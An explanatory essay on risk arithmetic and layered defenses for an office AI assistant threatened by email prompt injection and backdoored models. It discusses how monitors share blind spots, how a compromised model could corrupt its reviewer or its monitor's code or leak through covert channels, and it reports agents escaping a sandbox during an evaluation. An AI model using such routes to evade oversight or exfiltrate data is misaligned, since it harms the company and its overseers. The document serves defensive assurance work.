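This sum is valid even if the causes are related. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise note that adding up the doubts about several claims is safe even if the claims aren't independent, though often very cautious, whereas multiplying the confidence in each claim requires independence.

The figures show what kind of evidence each branch needs. Suppose the assistant receives 100 emails with hidden instructions a year. Staying within 0.4% means that no more than one in 25,000 can succeed. Showing this by testing alone would take about 75,000 attacks without a single success, and real attackers would still try wording that the tests didn't include. Case A therefore has to rest mainly on the design's structure. A reviewer can read the interpreter's code and check whether text from the emails can reach the planner.

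For case B, the chance of a leak is

P(model has such a backdoor) × P(trigger occurs this year) × P(layers miss the theft)

If 5% of anonymous uploads had such a backdoor and the trigger were certain to occur, the layers could miss up to 4% of thefts and the branch would stay within its 0.2% limit. If only one upload in 1,000 had one, the branch would stay within that limit without any layers. Nobody has measured either rate, so a cautious company would set the first two factors to 1. The layers must then stop all but one theft in 500, but the argument no longer depends on signatures, scans or the uploader's honesty.

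Testing for this is easier than looking for the backdoor. The tester removes the planner and writes programs by hand that try to leak a fake contract in every way they can think of. The secrecy rule is ordinary code that treats every program the same way, so the tester doesn't need to know what triggers the backdoor. The test can still miss an unusual program, such as one that leaks the price through a covert channel.

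A developer's own safety argument for the model would help with cases B and D. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues found in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026) that developers don't currently give their customers such an argument. Customers have to treat the model largely as an unknown.

The secrecy rule appears in every row of the table. If someone saves the contract without its list of readers, case B loses its only barrier to the theft itself, and the other cases also lose part of their protection. The company therefore also needs defenses that don't use the list.

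### Layers that hold whatever the cause

Zeng and colleagues point out that the damage from a backdoored agent depends on the agent's permissions rather than on how much of the model the attacker changed. The damage from an injection or an honest mistake also depends on those permissions. To summarise Monday's supplier mail, the assistant needs to read one mail folder and send one message to Dana. If it has no other access during that job, it can't open the contract and so can't leak it.

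Kim and colleagues, in their survey of agent security, rate agents on seven dimensions from least to most flexible, and observe that more flexibility generally gives attackers more options. The office assistant is near the flexible end of most of these dimensions. The company could limit it to named folders instead of all files, a fixed list of tools, and memory that lasts one session. It could also display replies as plain text, which would close the route EchoLeak used. Each limit makes the assistant somewhat less useful, so a company would probably want several versions for different jobs.

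Access can also be temporary. In TACIT, described in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, a program receives access to a folder for one block of code, and the compiler rejects any attempt to keep the access after the block ends. The company or the user, rather than the planner, should decide what each job may access, because a backdoored planner would choose the contracts folder.

Rules that check each step separately can still fail, because an agent may read a secret in one permitted step and send it out in another. A job that has to open the contract should therefore lose the ability to send mail outside the company, at least until someone approves the message.

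A sandbox enforces such limits from outside the agent. The operating system decides which files the agent's program can see and whether it can open a network connection. The office assistant's program would run in a sandbox that contains no passwords. A small mail service outside the sandbox would hold the mail password and accept only requests in a fixed format. If a backdoor then made the assistant run a script from the attacker's server, the script would find neither the password nor the contract.

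Sandboxes do fail, as when a configuration error left Anthropic's test models online. Agents can also break out of them. Zeng and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that its agents bypassed isolation controls during an evaluation in July 2026 and compromised part of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards for that evaluation, and an office assistant has much less reason to attack its surroundings. But a company that relies on a sandbox should have had the strongest model it can get try to break out of it.

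Blocking outbound traffic is the simplest of these layers. The network refuses connections to any address that isn't on a short list. Qwen's upload in Cohere's test failed because there was no outside connection. Allowing a large cloud provider's whole domain may also allow storage that the attacker rents there, so the company needs to choose the list carefully. It can also restrict mail with a gateway that holds any message addressed outside the company. The gateway doesn't rely on the contract's list of permitted readers, so it still works on a copy saved without one. However, it can't stop the assistant from sending the contract to a colleague who shouldn't see it.

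The company can reserve human approval for rare actions with serious consequences, such as sending an attachment to a new outside address. Ordinary code should take the recipient and file name from the tool call and show them to the approver. If the assistant writes the description instead, a compromised model can describe a theft as a routine delivery.

How much human approval adds depends on how reviewers respond to the requests. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested several automatic checks on 560 proposed agent actions that should have been blocked. One check, a language model acting as a judge, referred 47 of them to a human. The judge missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if every referral counts as a catch, and 9.8% if none does. Yang had no data on how human reviewers would have responded, so the true figure could be anywhere in between.

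Logs turn failed attempts into warnings. Clymer and colleagues consider a simple model in which each of n systems has the same independent probability p of causing a disaster, for a total risk of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. They reject it partly because a developer who sees a failed attempt will react to it. Suppose a backdoored assistant tries to steal the contract again and again. Each attempt succeeds 1% of the time and sets off an alarm 9% of the time. If nobody reads the alarms, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%. If the company shuts the assistant down at the first alarm, the chance that a theft succeeds before then is at most

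P(succeeds) / [P(succeeds) + P(caught)] = 0.01 / 0.10 = 10%

This assumes the attempts are independent, which may be too optimistic if the attacker learns from failures. It also does not protect against a backdoor that gets the contract out on its first attempt.

### Do the layers multiply?

Multiplying the layers' failure rates gives their combined failure rate only if the layers fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an example with ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion times, but if they always fail on the same occasions, nine of them add no protection and the combined rate stays at 10%.

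Most real layers are somewhere between these extremes. Take two layers that each miss one attack in ten. If their failures are independent, they both miss one attack in 100. Now suppose that 30% of each layer's failures have a cause that disables both. Of the 0.1, 0.03 is then shared and 0.07 belongs to each layer alone, so the joint rate is approximately

0.03 + 0.07² = 0.0349

or about one in 29. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the 30% share is the beta factor. These figures are illustrative, and the same formula gives the other rows below:

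| Layers | Share of failures with a common cause | Attacks that all layers miss |
|---|---|---|
| Two | None | 1 in 100 |
| Two | 30% | 1 in 29 |
| Three | 30%, affecting all three | 1 in 33 |
| Two | 5% | 1 in 71 |

Adding a third layer with the same weakness improves the result only from one in 29 to one in 33. Removing most of the causes the original two layers share helps far more.

Layers can fail together even if they have no parts in common, because some attacks are hard for everyone. Let b(x) be the chance that one layer misses attack x, and t(x) the chance that the other does. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the standard result for layers that fail independently on any particular attack:

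P(both miss) = mean of b × mean of t + Cov(b, t)

The covariance is positive when attacks that are hard for one layer to catch tend to be hard for the other. Suppose 90% of attacks are easy to catch and each layer misses 5% of them, while 10% are hard and each layer misses 55%. Each layer then misses 10% overall, as before, but 3.25% of attacks, or about one in 31, get past both. An attacker who discovers which attacks are hard to catch will send only those, and about 30% of them will get past both layers.

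#### Evidence from software

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the classic experiment on this question. The experiment tested a popular method for making software reliable, which was to have several teams write the same program separately, run all the versions and accept the majority's answer. Calculations of the method's reliability assumed that the versions would fail independently.

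Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defense program, each working alone. The versions were very reliable, and six never failed in a million random tests. But on 1,255 of the tests, more than one version failed, about ten times as often as would be expected if the versions failed independently. On two tests, eight of the 27 failed together. About half of the faults occurred in more than one version, and some of these appeared in versions from both universities. For example, several programmers forgot the case where three points lie on a straight line and the corner of the angle is the middle point.

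Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one small program and didn't show the method to be useless. A repeat with AI programmers supports both the result and the warning. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents write 48 acceptable versions of the same program, using models from several companies and three programming languages. At least two versions failed together on 429 of a million tests, when 115 would be expected if they failed independently. But majority votes among three versions failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for a single version.

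Voting among several versions of a program helps more when the versions come from different models than when one model writes them all. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among three versions gave 43% of the improvement that would have been achieved if the versions had failed independently, but less than 30% when all the versions came from the same model.

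#### Evidence from language models

Using a second developer's model as the reviewer doesn't guarantee independent mistakes either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Models used as graders tended to overrate weaker models, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have made the same mistake. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google across 568 questions, although some of the models may have seen some of the answers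 in training.

Yang's tests are closer to the office assistant case, because the checks had to stop dangerous tool calls. One check was a set of 174 fixed text patterns, which missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions. The others were language models acting as judges. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions, and 5.2% got past both, almost five times the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. Only 1.3% got past both the fixed patterns and one of those judges, close to the 1.4% expected on the same assumption.

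Yang expresses such results as a number of independent layers:

ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the separate miss rates)

When referrals to a human counted as misses, any two judges together were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and the patterns plus one judge were equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1. The illustrative pair with 30% shared failures would be equivalent to about 1.5. Adding a judge from another company made little difference.

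This supports combining a model with ordinary code rather than with another model. But Yang's tests did not include an attacker who adapted to the checks, and Yang's statistical test could not establish that the patterns and the judges were independent. The patterns also missed 53% of the dangerous actions on a set of cloud-computing tasks they weren't designed for, so they would be a weak layer on such tasks even if they failed independently of the judges.

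A layer's own miss rate also turned out to be a poor guide to what it adds to the combination. Extra patterns for cloud computing cut the pattern layer's miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that three judges together had let through. A company should therefore measure how often the whole combination fails, as well as how often each part fails.

The assurance argument also needs to include how often the layers fail together, not just how often they all work. If two layers each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, both work in 81% of cases and both fail in 1%. If they always fail together, both work in 90% of cases, which looks better, but both fail in the other 10%. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) warns about this effect in a design for agents, where one safety estimate rises from 0.785 to 0.860 as shared failures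 become more common.

### Shared faults to look for

Much of the correlation in these experiments may come from the difficulty of the cases. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of defenses built around a single model, difficulty accounted for 71% of the association between their failures. A compromised model creates a much more direct connection, because the attacker may control several layers at once. The company should look for at least these faults:

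- A reviewer runs on the suspect checkpoint. A phrase that triggers the assistant's backdoor can also make the reviewer approve the result.
- A label checker asks the suspect model which inputs influenced an action, so a backdoor can corrupt the labels too.
- The suspect model wrote the monitor's code or its tests. The code runs without the model, but it may contain an exception that lets one address through, and the tests may avoid that address.
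- One administrator account controls the policy, the logs and the stored checkpoint. Anyone who takes it over can change all three.
- Every layer follows the same mistaken instruction. If the company wrongly lists the consultant as a permitted reader, the secrecy rule and the person approving the message will probably both let the contract go.

The experiment by Ron and colleagues gives an example of the last fault. Many of the coding agents' shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, and using a different model or programming language doesn't fix an ambiguous specification.

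Ghanem proposes a way to measure whether a reviewer shares the blind spots of the model it reviews. Testers divide the reviewer's miss rate on the model's own errors by its miss rate on similar errors planted separately. A result of 1 suggests independence. If the reviewer misses 30% of the model's errors but only 12% of the planted ones, the result is 2.5. The method could reveal shared habits, but it can't rule out a shared backdoor, because the testers don't know the trigger and so can't include it in the test. Ghanem also says that nobody has directly measured how often failures coincide when models from one family write, defend and test the same software.

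For backdoors, a company therefore has to separate the layers by design. The rules that protect the contract should run as ordinary code that people or a different developer's model wrote, under an account that the assistant can't reach. Human reviewers need some separation too because, as Ghanem notes, a person who reads the model's verdict first is no longer an independent check.

### Do assurance arguments create false confidence?

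A tidy argument with a low overall risk estimate can make a system look safer than its evidence warrants. The people who write it usually want the system approved, so they tend to look for supporting evidence and stop when they have enough. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, even though it had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case missed serious dangers and that the people who prepared it had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

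The numbers can also be misleading. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a review by Graydon and Holloway of 12 methods for calculating confidence in such arguments, all of which could produce implausible results. Barrett and colleagues add two newer problems, the pressure to release AI systems quickly and the use of AI to write the documents. People used to have to understand a system to write an argument about it, so the argument was reasonable evidence that they did. A language model can now produce a coherent argument that nobody at the company understands. Barrett and colleagues also warn that someone might attack the assurance process, for instance by altering test results.

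Supporters of the method reply that most of this comes from collecting only favourable evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking a separate team to write a countercase, which argues that the top claim is false. The office assistant's countercase would argue that the contract will leak, and one sound defeater would be enough to support it. Clymer and colleagues similarly want regulators to review a "risk case" alongside each safety case, and auditors to keep looking for evidence that would justify withdrawing an approval.

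Barrett and colleagues would also test the person who makes the decision, who should be able to explain the argument, reason with it, predict what the system will do, challenge weak steps and revise the argument when the facts change. The decision-maker should also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. For example, the manager approving the office assistant might have to predict what happens when an employee saves the contract under a new name without its list of readers. If the manager can't answer, either the argument has a defeater or the manager doesn't fully understand it, and both are reasons to delay approval.

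This reply is sensible, but little evidence supports it. Barrett and colleagues tried their method on an invented robotics company and on a published argument about AI risk. They designed the tests for decision-makers but did not give them to anyone, so it's unclear whether the tests would reduce false confidence. Doing without a written argument isn't obviously safer, because the company would still depend on the contract's list of readers being right but might never have asked anyone to check it.

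An assurance argument also goes out of date when the model changes. During Yang's tests, one provider answered 50 of 112 batches of requests with a model version Yang had not intended to use, and Yang could reliably detect this only from the version recorded with each call. If the same thing happened to the office assistant, the company's tests would no longer apply to the model in use. Each time the program starts, it should therefore check that the model is the one named in the top claim, and not run if it isn't.
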